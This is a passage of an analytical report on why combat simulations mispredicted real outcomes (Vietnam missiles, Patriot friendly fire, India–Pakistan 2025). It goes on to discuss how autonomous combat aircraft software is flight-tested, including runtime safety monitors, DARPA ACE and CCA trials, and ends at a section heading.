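Real combat would be the best check on simulated combat, but as of early December 2026 there is no public report of an autonomous fighter in air combat. Turkey's Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet designed for fighter missions, is probably the closest to it. The first three entered service on 19 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*. The programme has flown about 600 test and training sorties, according to *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational* (Newdick, 2026). A Kızılelma first hit an aerial target beyond visual range in November 2025, in a test reported in *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (Yaylali, 2025). The American CCAs are still in testing too. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate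 air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes their first practice of beyond-visual-range tactics as a group, and *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* (Greenbaum, 2026) describes live missile shots as a step closer to combat.

The only combat record available for comparison comes from crewed aircraft and ground-based air defences. The best-known cases show which prediction errors have mattered. They are famous partly because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often predictions fail.

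### American missiles over Vietnam

The US Air Force sent the F-4C Phantom to war in 1965 with four radar-guided Sparrow missiles, four heat-seeking Sidewinders and no gun. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2010) reports that earlier tests had predicted hit rates of 71% for Sparrows and 68% for Sidewinders. During Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, 27 of 340 Sparrows (8%) and 29 of 187 Sidewinders (16%) hit, according to CSBA's *Why America’s Mighty Military Doesn’t Always Dominate the Battlefield*.

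The Air Force's own trials of the F-4C provided little evidence that could have corrected the forecast. In 1964 the service planned 46 Sparrow shots but flew 17 sorties and launched four Sparrows and no Sidewinders. The scoring equipment failed on all four launches. The evaluation still called the aircraft's air-to-air capability "somewhat apparent". Even four hits would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%, by the zero-failure formula.

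The larger mistake was expecting the wrong kind of fight. Engineers had designed both missiles to hit bombers flying high and straight, but the North Vietnamese MiGs were small fighters that turned hard, often at low altitude. The F-4's missile control computer was also designed for use against bombers, so it gave crews poor guidance on when to fire at a MiG.

The forecast also left out the rules of engagement. The F-4's radar could detect a MiG at 30 to 35 miles, and the plan was to fire Sparrows from three to five miles without seeing the target. But the aircraft had no reliable electronic means of telling friend from foe, so crews often had to identify the target by eye. In the F-4C's first victory, on 10 July 1965, the crews detected two MiGs at 33 miles but were too close to use their Sparrows by the time they had identified them. They fired eight Sidewinders and shot both MiGs down.

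Suppose a similar rule applied to the hypothetical boundary patrol. The patrol's software is designed to fire at 60 kilometres, but the commander may approve a target only after seeing a camera image taken from within 10 kilometres. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, the patrol aircraft would have to fly towards the intruder for another 83 seconds, and the intruder could fire throughout.

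#### Where the Sparrow shots failed

In 1968 the US Navy sent a team under Captain Frank Ault to find out why its missiles did so badly. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) covers almost 600 Navy and Air Force missiles and puts the chance of a kill at about one in ten firing attempts. It also gives success rates for each step of a Sparrow shot. (The fleet figure in the first row below is the product of two rates in the report, 0.57 for the control system and 0.65 for the missile.)

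| Step | New missiles in tests | Fleet missiles fired in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system and missile both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| No misfire | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew makes no error | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuse works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| **All steps succeed** | **0.57** | **0.23** | **0.13** |

Most of the fall from 0.57 to 0.13 had already happened before the missiles reached Vietnam. The control system and missile worked together about half as often in the fleet as in tests of new equipment, so a planner who used the fleet's results would have predicted 0.23, which is still too high but much closer. Combat then added crew errors and more misfires, while the fuse worked about as well as it had at home.

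Naval Air Systems Command traces most of the misfires to a change of launcher. Engineers had designed the Sparrow to leave the aircraft along a rail, then adapted it to a launcher that pushes it out, and a quarter of combat firings failed at this step. Fino describes another fault, in which heat and humidity turned the compound that sealed the F-4's electrical connectors into a tarry gum. Replacing all 600 connectors on an aircraft took 2,000 hours of work.

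The combat rates make the missiles look somewhat worse than they were, because crews sometimes fired without expecting a hit. Before one fight in April 1966, an F-4 flight agreed to fire during its identification pass, mainly to put the MiGs on the defensive. Range tests don't include such shots. Excluding them wouldn't make the forecast accurate, though. An Air Force team found that four Sparrows fired under ideal conditions on 23 and 24 April had all missed, and it could not explain why.

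According to Hankins (2013), the Navy responded by training its pilots specifically for air combat, while the Air Force concentrated on better equipment. When heavy bombing resumed in 1972, the Navy's results improved and the Air Force's got worse. A ground radar system introduced for the last three months of the campaign then helped even more than the Navy's training had. Modest wartime changes to the missiles made little difference, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Flashback air to air missile reliability problems during the air war*. After the war, the services began work on a new missile that became the AIM-120.

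Predictions could also be too pessimistic. An Air Force study of May 1966 predicted that three F-4s would be lost for every MiG-21 shot down. It assumed that the aircraft would fight above 30,000 feet, but a follow-up in December found that most combat took place below 20,000 feet, where the F-4 had a slight advantage. According to a later briefing cited by Fino, the first study was meant to justify bombing the MiGs' airfields. Testers of autonomous aircraft may face similar pressure, though usually to make optimistic predictions.

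### How modest errors compound

A shot succeeds only if every step does, so the success rates in the Sparrow table multiply. Suppose a simulator gives these rates for five steps, each counted only when the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Simulator | A tenth worse |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the target | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Identify it | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Launch in good conditions | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Guide the missile to it | 0.80 | 0.72 |
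| Destroy it | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| **All five** | **0.52** | **0.31** |

Each rate in the second column is only a tenth lower, but together these differences mean the patrol would need about five shots to achieve what the simulator predicts it would with three. More steps would widen the gap, and with ten, the same error in each would cut the overall rate by almost two thirds.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If the success rates for three of the five steps were a tenth lower than the simulator predicts and the other two were a tenth higher, the overall rate would be 0.46, close to the predicted 0.52. But a single wrong assumption can cause errors in the same direction at several steps. A low, turning target is harder to track on radar, harder to fire at correctly and harder for the missile to follow, so a simulator that assumes the targets are bombers overestimates success at all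 three steps.

The table for the Sparrow also shows that faults in the control system and missile were worth fixing before crew errors. Raising the crew's combat rate from 0.68 to the fleet's 0.96 would increase the total from 0.13 to 0.18. Raising the rate for the control system and missile from 0.34 to 0.72, the rate for new ones, would increase it to 0.27.

### The Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003

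The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its assigned job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that eight of these engagements succeeded and one probably did.

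Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April (The Register, 2004). The system had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes on radars. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

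The Patriot was designed in the expectation of heavy missile attacks. Such attacks leave little time to think, so the system worked largely automatically and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. No one published a forecast of how often Patriots would hit friendly aircraft. The actual war had nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights.

Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,000, which ordinary testing would probably miss. If testers had simulated 3,000 friendly flights at that rate, there would have been an 86% chance that no friendly aircraft was shot down. Yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives friendly fire as 18% of the Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine missiles in eleven engagements. The share is so high because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. If the numbers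 had been equal, the same error rate would have made only about one engagement in 20,000 a mistake. Testers therefore need to count mistakes per friendly aircraft encountered, then estimate how many friendly aircraft a real campaign would involve.

The Defense Science Board identifies several failures, but says there is often too little data to establish their exact causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. The links between Patriot batteries, surveillance aircraft and ships were much weaker than commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". A simulation in which every unit shared one accurate picture would not have shown this problem.

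The board recommended giving operators more control, which helps only if they have the information and skill to use it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had faded. The British inquiry into the Tornado likewise described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology but lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

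### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On the night of 7 May 2025, about 110 Indian and Pakistani aircraft fought for an hour, with each side staying in its own airspace. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025) reconstructs the battle for Reuters from interviews with anonymous officials on both sides, most of them Pakistani. Two Indian officials said that faulty intelligence had led Rafale pilots to believe they were out of range of the Chinese-made PL-15 missiles carried by Pakistan's J-10 fighters. The pilots thought the missile could reach only about 150 kilometres, the range widely cited for its export version.

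Much else about the battle is disputed or uncertain.

| Question | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Did India lose a Rafale? | US officials say so, and France's air chief says he has seen evidence of it. India has not acknowledged the loss. |
| How far away was the J-10 when it fired? | About 200 km according to Pakistani officials, and further according to Indian ones. |
| Did electronic attack confuse the Indian pilots? | Pakistani officials say it did. Indian officials deny it for the Rafales but accept that it disrupted the Sukhoi fighters. |
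| Did China supply live data during the fighting? | India's deputy army chief says so but gave no evidence. Pakistan denies it. |

Independent analysts are more cautious about the missile's role. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in The Wire's *Long Range Export Version of Chinese Missile Led to Loss*, says wreckage suggests the PL-15E "may have contributed" to India's losses, possibly from beyond its official range of "145 kilometres+". RUSI's *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes* notes that public sources show no definitive wreckage for some claims.

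These accounts contain no report that India simulated the battle beforehand. If it did, the simulator probably used the same estimate. With the missile's range fixed at 150 kilometres, a shot from 200 kilometres would fall short in every trial. Testers could instead simulate the patrol against missiles with ranges of 150, 200 and 250 kilometres. If the patrol holds the boundary against the 150-kilometre missile but not the 200-kilometre one, the air force knows that its result depends on an intelligence estimate.

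Part of the gap may come from what "range" means, since a missile can hit an approaching target from farther away than a fleeing one. A hypothetical missile that flies 150 kilometres in 125 seconds could hit a target approaching at 250 metres per second if launched from 181 kilometres away, but it could hit a target fleeing at that speed only if launched from within 119 kilometres. Without knowing the Rafale's course, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

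Pakistani officials told Shah and Patel that a datalink passed radar tracks from a Swedish-made surveillance aircraft to the J-10s. Experts said this let the fighters switch off their own radars and approach undetected. The Modern War Institute says the surveillance aircraft may also have helped guide the missiles in flight. A simulated J-10 that has to use its own radar would give its opponent a warning that the real one may not have given, even if the simulated missile had the right range.

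Other Indian officials blamed orders. India's defence attaché in Jakarta said the losses happened only because political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military sites and air defences. This explanation helps protect the air force's reputation, but it is compatible with the one about range, since pilots could have been under that order and also misjudged the missile. India then changed its tactics, and on 10 May it said it had struck at least nine air bases and radar sites. Even a perfect simulation of the first night would therefore have been out of date within three days.

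### Predictions that held up

In the Patriot case, training exercises correctly predicted the identification problem. The identification system had performed poorly in many of them, and the Defense Science Board writes that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix the system. The exercises used real equipment and crews, so they could reveal a weakness that a simulator might have left out. They didn't prevent the deaths because nobody made a robust repair.

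Another fairly good prediction came from Feather Duster, a series of mock fights in 1965 in which US Air Force pilots flew F-4Cs against F-86Hs standing in for the MiG-17. The final report concluded that the MiG-17 and MiG-21 would out-turn American fighters below about nine tenths of the speed of sound, and the programme warned crews to stay out of slow turning fights. After a fight in April 1966, one F-4 pilot made the same judgement about Soviet fighters at gun range. But Fino also describes fights in which several MiGs forced an F-4 to turn anyway, so the advice, though sound, was hard to follow.

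Feather Duster's main finding was about which aircraft turns better, which depends mostly on aerodynamics. Predicting a kill rate also requires knowing where the aircraft will fight, what the rules of engagement will allow, and what each side's crews will do.

### Sorting the causes

This table lists the main causes of wrong predictions, with one example of each and a way to test for it in simulation.

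| Cause | Example | What to include in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the enemy | Range of the PL-15 | Weapons well beyond the best estimate |
| Missing rules of engagement | Visual identification over Vietnam | The expected rules, and stricter ones |
| Clutter and electronic attack | Disruption of India's Sukhois | Sensors and links that fail together |
| Human decisions | Patriot crews who trusted the software | Real operators, or measured delays and error rates |
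| An enemy who adapts | North Vietnam's new tactics | Opponents trained against the current software |
| Equipment in poor condition | Sparrow misfires | Failure rates from equipment in service |
| Wrong mix of situations | Friendly flights around the Patriots | Realistic numbers of friendly aircraft |

North Vietnam took months to adapt after losing two MiGs in July 1965. It flew few fighter missions while it developed ways to direct fighters from the ground and brought in the MiG-21 and surface-to-air missiles. Its fighters claimed four more American aircraft before the Americans claimed another MiG in April 1966. Radar clutter, meaning echoes from the ground, is the hardest cause to isolate. One F-4 pilot said that being near the ground had made his missiles much less effective, but clutter is only one possible reason.

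The planners' worst mistakes seem to have been about the circumstances of the fight. They expected bombers instead of fighters, missile attacks instead of skies crowded with friendly aircraft, and safety at a distance where there was none. The Sparrow's fuse and the MiG's turning ability were fairly predictable. The exception was the Sparrow's reliability, which was much worse than tests of new missiles had suggested, as the fleet's own firings would have revealed.

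### What carries over to autonomous aircraft

Autonomous aircraft would avoid some of the errors that crews made over Vietnam. In April 1966 an F-4 pilot wanted to fire a Sidewinder but fired a Sparrow instead, because his seat harness had locked and he couldn't reach the selector switch. Software doesn't have to reach for a switch, and it won't fire outside its launch limits in the excitement of a fight. But it will also follow limits that are wrong. If developers trained a policy with a missile model suited to bomber targets, every aircraft in the fleet would fire at fighters from the wrong positions.

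Maintenance problems apply equally to uncrewed aircraft, whose missiles can misfire as easily as those on crewed aircraft. The plan is to fly CCAs less than crewed fighters. Their missiles may wear out more slowly if they are carried less, but faults in the aircraft may also stay hidden for longer. Tests with new missiles and freshly serviced aircraft won't reveal either effect.

Rules of engagement may restrict an uncrewed aircraft more than a crewed one. If the rules require visual identification, a pilot can look at the target, but an uncrewed aircraft needs either a camera and a working link or a crewed fighter close enough to look. Simulations should include the time this identification takes and the chance that it fails.

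CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) presents the US military's experience with the Patriot as something it can draw on as it adopts more autonomous systems. The comparison is closest for a CCA whose commander approves each shot, because that commander, like a Patriot crew, may come to trust the software after many correct recommendations. It is weaker for manoeuvring, because a Patriot battery mainly decides what to shoot at, while a CCA also chooses where to fly and can put itself in danger without firing.

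Air forces will also adapt to surprises differently with CCAs. Indian commanders could change their pilots' tactics within days by giving new orders. An air force could tell a CCA to keep further away just as quickly if the aircraft's software already accepts such a limit. A new tactic that requires retraining would also need new tests, and the air force would have to decide how many to skip at a time when it was losing aircraft.

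## Moving from simulation to flight tests

Flight tests replace the simulated parts of a fight with real ones. An air force does this in steps, partly for safety and partly because unexpected behavior is easier to explain when only one thing has changed. If the patrol software first flew on a new aircraft against real opponents and the aircraft left its assigned area, the cause could be the software, the computer, the flight controls, the wind or the opponents' tactics.

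| Step | What is real for the first time | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Real software in the loop | The mission code the aircraft will carry | Messages in the wrong format or units |
| Real computer in the loop | The aircraft's own computer and wiring | Late decisions, full memory |
| Surrogate aircraft | Air, engine, navigation and radio links | Gusts, drift, lost messages |
| Live aircraft against simulated opponents | Hard manoeuvring in response to an enemy | Commands the aircraft can't follow in time |
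| Live against live | An opponent that sensors can detect | Missed detections, swapped tracks |
| Intended aircraft in an exercise | The final airframe, its users and many other aircraft | Overloaded pilots, crowded radio channels |

Programmes often combine or skip steps. An Air Force Research Laboratory official quoted in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes only three: testing in a digital environment, exploring new behaviour quickly in a crewed test aircraft, and flying uncrewed aircraft for final validation.

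### Real software and real computers

A software-in-the-loop test runs the flight version of the mission code with a simulated aircraft on an ordinary computer. This code often differs from the code the developers used for training, and engineers can introduce mistakes when they connect it to the aircraft's other systems. For example, if the policy outputs a turn of 1 degree but the flight controls read the number as radians, the aircraft will turn 57 degrees. A shared interface standard makes such mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Livermore and Leonard warn that software can comply with an open standard and still fail on a particular aircraft, because each type needs its own layer of code to connect the standard to its systems.

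A hardware-in-the-loop test adds the aircraft's own computer to the simulation. The simulator sends it sensor data through the real connectors and receives its commands back. Testers mainly measure timing, and an average can hide occasional late decisions. If the software makes ten decisions a second, each one has to be ready within 0.1 seconds. It may take 0.04 seconds on average, but 0.35 seconds once in 10,000 decisions, perhaps when many tracks appear together. A 20-minute patrol contains 12,000 decisions, so about one per patrol will be late. Testers can also pull out a cable or briefly cut the power to see whether the software recovers.

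The real computer can't run faster than real time, so one test rig can run only 72 patrols a day. It would need more than a year for the 30,000 trials that took ten days in simulation. Testers therefore have to choose which trials to rerun. They might rerun every failure that their searches found, plus a few hundred random trials, and check whether the results match those from the faster simulation.

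### Surrogate aircraft and simulated opponents

A surrogate is a different, available aircraft that flies the software before the intended one does. It exposes the software to wind, vibration, navigation errors and real radio links, and losing it would matter less to an air force than losing the intended aircraft. American testers have used the MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics built before its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and the BQM-177A, a jet normally used as a target.

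The weakness of a surrogate is that it performs differently from the intended aircraft. A surrogate flying at 200 metres per second and pulling 3 g turns with a radius of 1.4 kilometres. The intended patrol aircraft, flying at 300 metres per second and pulling 5 g, needs 1.9 kilometres. Software that starts its turn 1.6 kilometres from the edge of the box would therefore keep the surrogate inside but let the patrol aircraft leave.

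A real aircraft can be tested in flight against simulated opponents. A computer on the ground or on board calculates where the simulated enemy is and sends its position to the mission software as if a sensor had found it. ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes such a test over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California on 11 December 2025. Two BQM-177As flew under Hivemind, mission autonomy software from Shield AI. A virtual F/A-18 led them and assigned them patrol positions to defend, and they responded when two simulated aircraft tried to move in. Livermore and Leonard recommend this arrangement as an early step in testing uncrewed wingmen, because the pilot can practise giving orders without flying next to an unproven aircraft.

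Testers use simulated aircraft to test collision avoidance. A real aircraft flies straight at a simulated one, so nothing gets hit if the software fails. The sensors that would have to detect a real aircraft need a separate test. This approach is sensible for safety, but even if both tests succeed, the connection between the sensors and the software remains untested.

Delay matters more in these mixed tests than in pure simulation, because the two halves of the fight run in different places. In a fight at 60 kilometres, a delay of 0.1 seconds puts a simulated opponent about 30 metres from where it should be, which hardly matters, but in a gun fight the same delay can decide the result. Under the rules of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a gun did damage only within about 17 feet to either side of the aim line at a range of 1,000 feet. An opponent crossing at 600 feet per second moves 60 feet in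 0.1 seconds, so a perfectly aimed shot would miss unless the software corrected for the delay.

Flight tests usually simulate the missile too. A computer takes the real aircraft's position and speed at launch, runs a model of the missile's flight, and records a hit or a miss. If the developers used the same model for training, the missile results from live and simulated fights will match even when both are wrong.

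### Runtime assurance

Nobody can prove in advance that a learned policy will never fly its aircraft out of the box or into the ground. Runtime assurance lets it fly anyway. A separate, simpler monitor watches the aircraft and takes control when the main software is about to break a safety limit. For the edge of the patrol's box, it could work like this:

1. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and heading.
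2. It calculates how much room the aircraft would need to turn away if the turn began at the next check.
3. If there is enough room, it passes the mission software's command to the flight controls.
4. If there isn't, it blocks that command and switches to a fallback controller, which does nothing except roll the aircraft and turn it away from the edge at 5 g.
5. It returns control once the aircraft is heading inwards with some distance to spare. Without that extra distance, control could flip back and forth at the edge.

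The switching condition in the second step depends on the heading. If θ is the angle between the aircraft's path and the edge, and r is the turn radius, then

room needed = distance covered while rolling + r × (1 − cos θ) + wind drift + navigation error

An aircraft flying straight at the edge needs 3.2 kilometres of room, while one approaching at 30 degrees needs only 1.1. These distances use the figures from the section on modelling, which are one second to roll, a 50-metre-per-second wind towards the edge, and half a kilometre of navigation error. A monitor that switched at 3.2 kilometres whatever the heading would be simpler, but it would close off about a sixth of the box.

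With this arrangement, engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller, all of which can be small and predictable. The mission software can be as complicated as its developers like, and they can change it between flights without repeating the whole safety review. Livermore and Leonard add that testers can then fly more aggressive tests and find the software's limits sooner.

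The boundary between safe and unsafe flight is also hard to define in advance. The edge of a box on a map is among the easiest to define. But a fighter may be close to the ground, the edge of the box and another aircraft at once, and a turn that avoids one may lead into another. The monitor also depends on accurate inputs. If it uses the same faulty position as the mission software, neither will detect that the aircraft has left the box.

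A monitor can't prevent some prohibited events. It can easily enforce the rule about holding fire, because that requires only a clock and the time of the last valid message. But it can't stop a shot at an airliner that the tracking software has labelled as an intruder unless it has an independent way to identify aircraft.

#### What a protected flight proves

Suppose the patrol aircraft make 40 flights without leaving the box, but the monitor takes over 12 times. The flights are evidence about the mission software and the monitor together. Without the monitor, the aircraft might have left the box fewer than 12 times, because the monitor allows for worst-case wind and navigation error and can take over when the software would still have turned in time. Testers can estimate how often the aircraft would have left by rerunning those 12 moments in simulation with the monitor off.

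If the fielded aircraft will carry the same monitor used in the flight tests, the relevant result is for the aircraft and monitor together, and the simulated trials should include the monitor too. If the monitor is only for testing, a clean record with it doesn't show that the aircraft would do as well without it.

Interventions also interrupt fights. Suppose the patrol flies 20 live fights, the monitor stops five of them, and the patrol wins 12 of the other 15. Its success rate is 80% if testers drop the interrupted fights, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60%, if it would have lost all five, to 85%, if it would have won them all. The low end is quite plausible, because software that is losing may take more risks near the ground or the edge. Testers should report interrupted fights separately instead of dropping them.

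### DARPA's ACE programme on the X-62A

The best-known flights of learned combat software come from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019 and included the AlphaDogfight Trials. Its test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft, such as the MQ-20. Using the X-62A let the programme skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

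The learned software first flew in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, split between ACE and the laboratory's own programme. The laboratory's agents fought beyond visual range against one simulated adversary, and ACE's agents fought simulated dogfights against other AI programs. Both had to stay within real airspace boundaries. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied ACE's software. The agents chose the manoeuvres, but a safety pilot on board could take over, and the weapons were simulated.

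Engineers could switch agents in minutes. An official from the laboratory's programme said the aircraft's safety trip system, which can disconnect the agent, let the team update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, said afterwards that there were no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. His remark is good evidence that simulation alone was not enough, but it does not show how far off the simulation was. DARPA's announcement does not describe the differences, though their size and kind matter a great deal. If the aircraft merely turned a little wider than predicted, engineers can correct the flight model and most of the simulated results will still hold. If the agents chose different manoeuvres because the real data arrived late or contained noise,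 thousands of simulated fights may describe behaviour that the real aircraft never shows.

#### Dogfights with crewed F-16s

In 2023 the X-62A fought real, piloted F-16s. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

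The live aircraft stayed much further apart than the simulated aircraft in the AlphaDogfight Trials, where more than half of the zone in which guns did damage was closer than the live aircraft ever came. The live fights couldn't show whether the winning program's head-on attacks at very short range would work on a real aircraft. They also didn't test whether the agents could find an opponent, because the agents were still given its position.

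Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. He doesn't report how often the automatic safety system intervened, or who won.

The programme made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or almost 5,000 lines per flight. The flights therefore tested a series of different versions. Even if all 21 had used the same version and none had needed a safety pilot, the true rate of flights needing a safety pilot could still have been as high as 13%, by the zero-failure formula.

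ACE also studied the people who would supervise such software. Cockpit sensors recorded the physical responses of pilots flying in L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa, to give researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI with the dogfight while they dealt with the wider battle. This research was closer to the CCA's planned use than the dogfights were.

### Helsing's software on the Gripen E

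In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and Helsing, a German defence company, announced that Helsing's Centaur software had controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights, starting on 28 May. Centaur flew the manoeuvres in beyond-visual-range fights and cued the pilot on board to fire. On the third flight, on 3 June, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

The Gripen E is a production fighter rather than a special test aircraft. Its flight-critical software is separate from its mission software, so engineers can add a program like Centaur without changing the software that keeps the aircraft in the air. Long-range combat also suits live testing better than dogfighting, because safety rules for avoiding collisions restrict tactics less when aircraft are tens of kilometres apart. But one flight against a live opponent is far too few to measure a success rate, and the missiles were not real.

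### Flight tests of collaborative combat aircraft

General Atomics flew the MQ-20 against two live aircraft on 11 June 2025, more than two months before the first flight of its YFQ-42A. Langford reports that the MQ-20 patrolled, intercepted the two aircraft and simulated a missile launch. It also switched in flight from the government's reference autonomy software to Hivemind. On 21 October an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 from a tablet, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). Army Recognition describes a later flight with the same two types that added a combat air patrol and a sequence for engaging an airborne threat.

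The intended aircraft then went through similar steps. The YFQ-42A's four-hour flight with Collins Aerospace's software was its first semi-autonomous mission, according to Military Times (2026). The YFQ-44A fired its missile in July. In early October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, almost a year after the same step with the MQ-20. D'Urso (2026) notes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that Anduril had already tested this kind of control with the real software and hardware in the loop. Crewed fighters had also flown beside both CCA types during the summer without controlling them. The group flight that Stassis describes, which used beyond-visual-range tactics, took place on 26 October, according to Comoglio (2026) in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*.

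The division of work varied from test to test.

| Test | What people decided | What the software decided | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-20, June 2025 | Not reported | How to intercept, and whether to engage | The missile |
| BQM-177As, December 2025 | Which positions to defend | How to respond to intruders | The lead aircraft and both opponents |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | Whether to fire | The firing sequence, within limits set by the pilot | The target |
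| F-22 with YFQ-44A, October 2026 | High-level tactical orders | The manoeuvres to carry them out | The combat tasks |

The aircraft that fired a real missile waited for a person's decision, while the one that made its own engagement decisions had no real missile. This is a sensible way to keep people safe, but we learn the least about weapons from the test with the most autonomy.

#### The missile shots

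Before the July shot, the U.S. Air Force flew the YFQ-44A with inert missiles attached to check its handling. It then tested the link between the aircraft and the weapon in a simulated environment to make sure the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. The missile fired over the Mojave Desert was also inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

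A real launch tests things that simulation handles badly, such as whether the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly. Many Sparrow missiles failed at this step over Vietnam. Clean separation is also what makes the YFQ-42A's first shot interesting, because the aircraft released its AIM-120 from an internal bay. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile's target was digital, like the one in July.

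A missile can't hit a digital target, so neither shot tested the fuse or the final seconds of guidance against a real aircraft. One successful launch is also very little evidence of reliability, since a system that failed 95% of the time would still succeed on one attempt in twenty.

#### Exercises

Engineers and test pilots usually run early flights. In April 2026 the Air Force gave the YFQ-44A to its Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how combat units will use CCAs. Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes a series of flights used to refine how to deploy the aircraft and keep it running. Problems preparing an aircraft between flights don't appear in a simulator that starts every trial with a full tank and no faults.

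The next step is Emerald Flag, a large exercise in Florida. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown there from Nevada, about 1,785 miles. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had said in September that the exercise would be the first live test of a complete chain of steps with CCAs, and the first time they joined an attack alongside older and newer crewed fighters. He gave modest examples of what the unit hoped to learn, such as whether the radio works and whether the button for designating a target works.

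An exercise is a good way to study those questions because many aircraft share the radio channels, so messages may arrive late or get lost in bursts. Testers can use the recorded gaps to replace the guesses in their link models. An exercise is a poor way to measure how well the mission software performs in combat, because few fights take place and the crews follow a plan. Emerald Flag is unlikely to produce enough engagements to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one.

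### The crash of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from an airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software after a joint review with the Air Force, and flights resumed on 21 May.

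The autopilot is part of the flight control software, not the mission autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, explained in an interview with Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the company's standard autopilot has flown almost 700,000 sorties on aircraft that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot that could make snap turns without overstressing the airframe, which had made only about 43 flights. Even if none of those flights had crashed, a crash rate of up to 7% would still have been possible.

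It is unclear from the company's statement and Alexander's account of the crash whether simulation had covered the fault. A simulator could miss a fault of this kind. Many simulators hold one figure for the aircraft's weight, which both the simulated aircraft and its autopilot use. The autopilot's figure is then always right, so no number of trials will show what happens when it is wrong.

Testers can set the aircraft's actual weight separately from the weight its autopilot uses, and vary the error. The speed at which a wing stalls rises with the square root of the weight, so if the aircraft is 20% heavier than the autopilot's figure, it will stall at a speed almost 10% higher than it would at that weight. This is only an illustration, as the public accounts don't mention a stall. A runtime monitor wouldn't necessarily help, because its fallback controller will fly the aircraft just as badly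 if it gets the weight from the same calculation.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, said the response to the crash supported its policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", as Breaking Defense reports. The policy makes good sense when no one is on board, because a fault found over the desert in April can be fixed before a war. But it works only for faults common enough to show up in the number of test flights an air force can afford. A fault that causes one crash in every 1,000 flights would probably have stayed hidden through the whole test programme, and simulation is the only practical way to look for it.

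### Using flight data to correct the simulator

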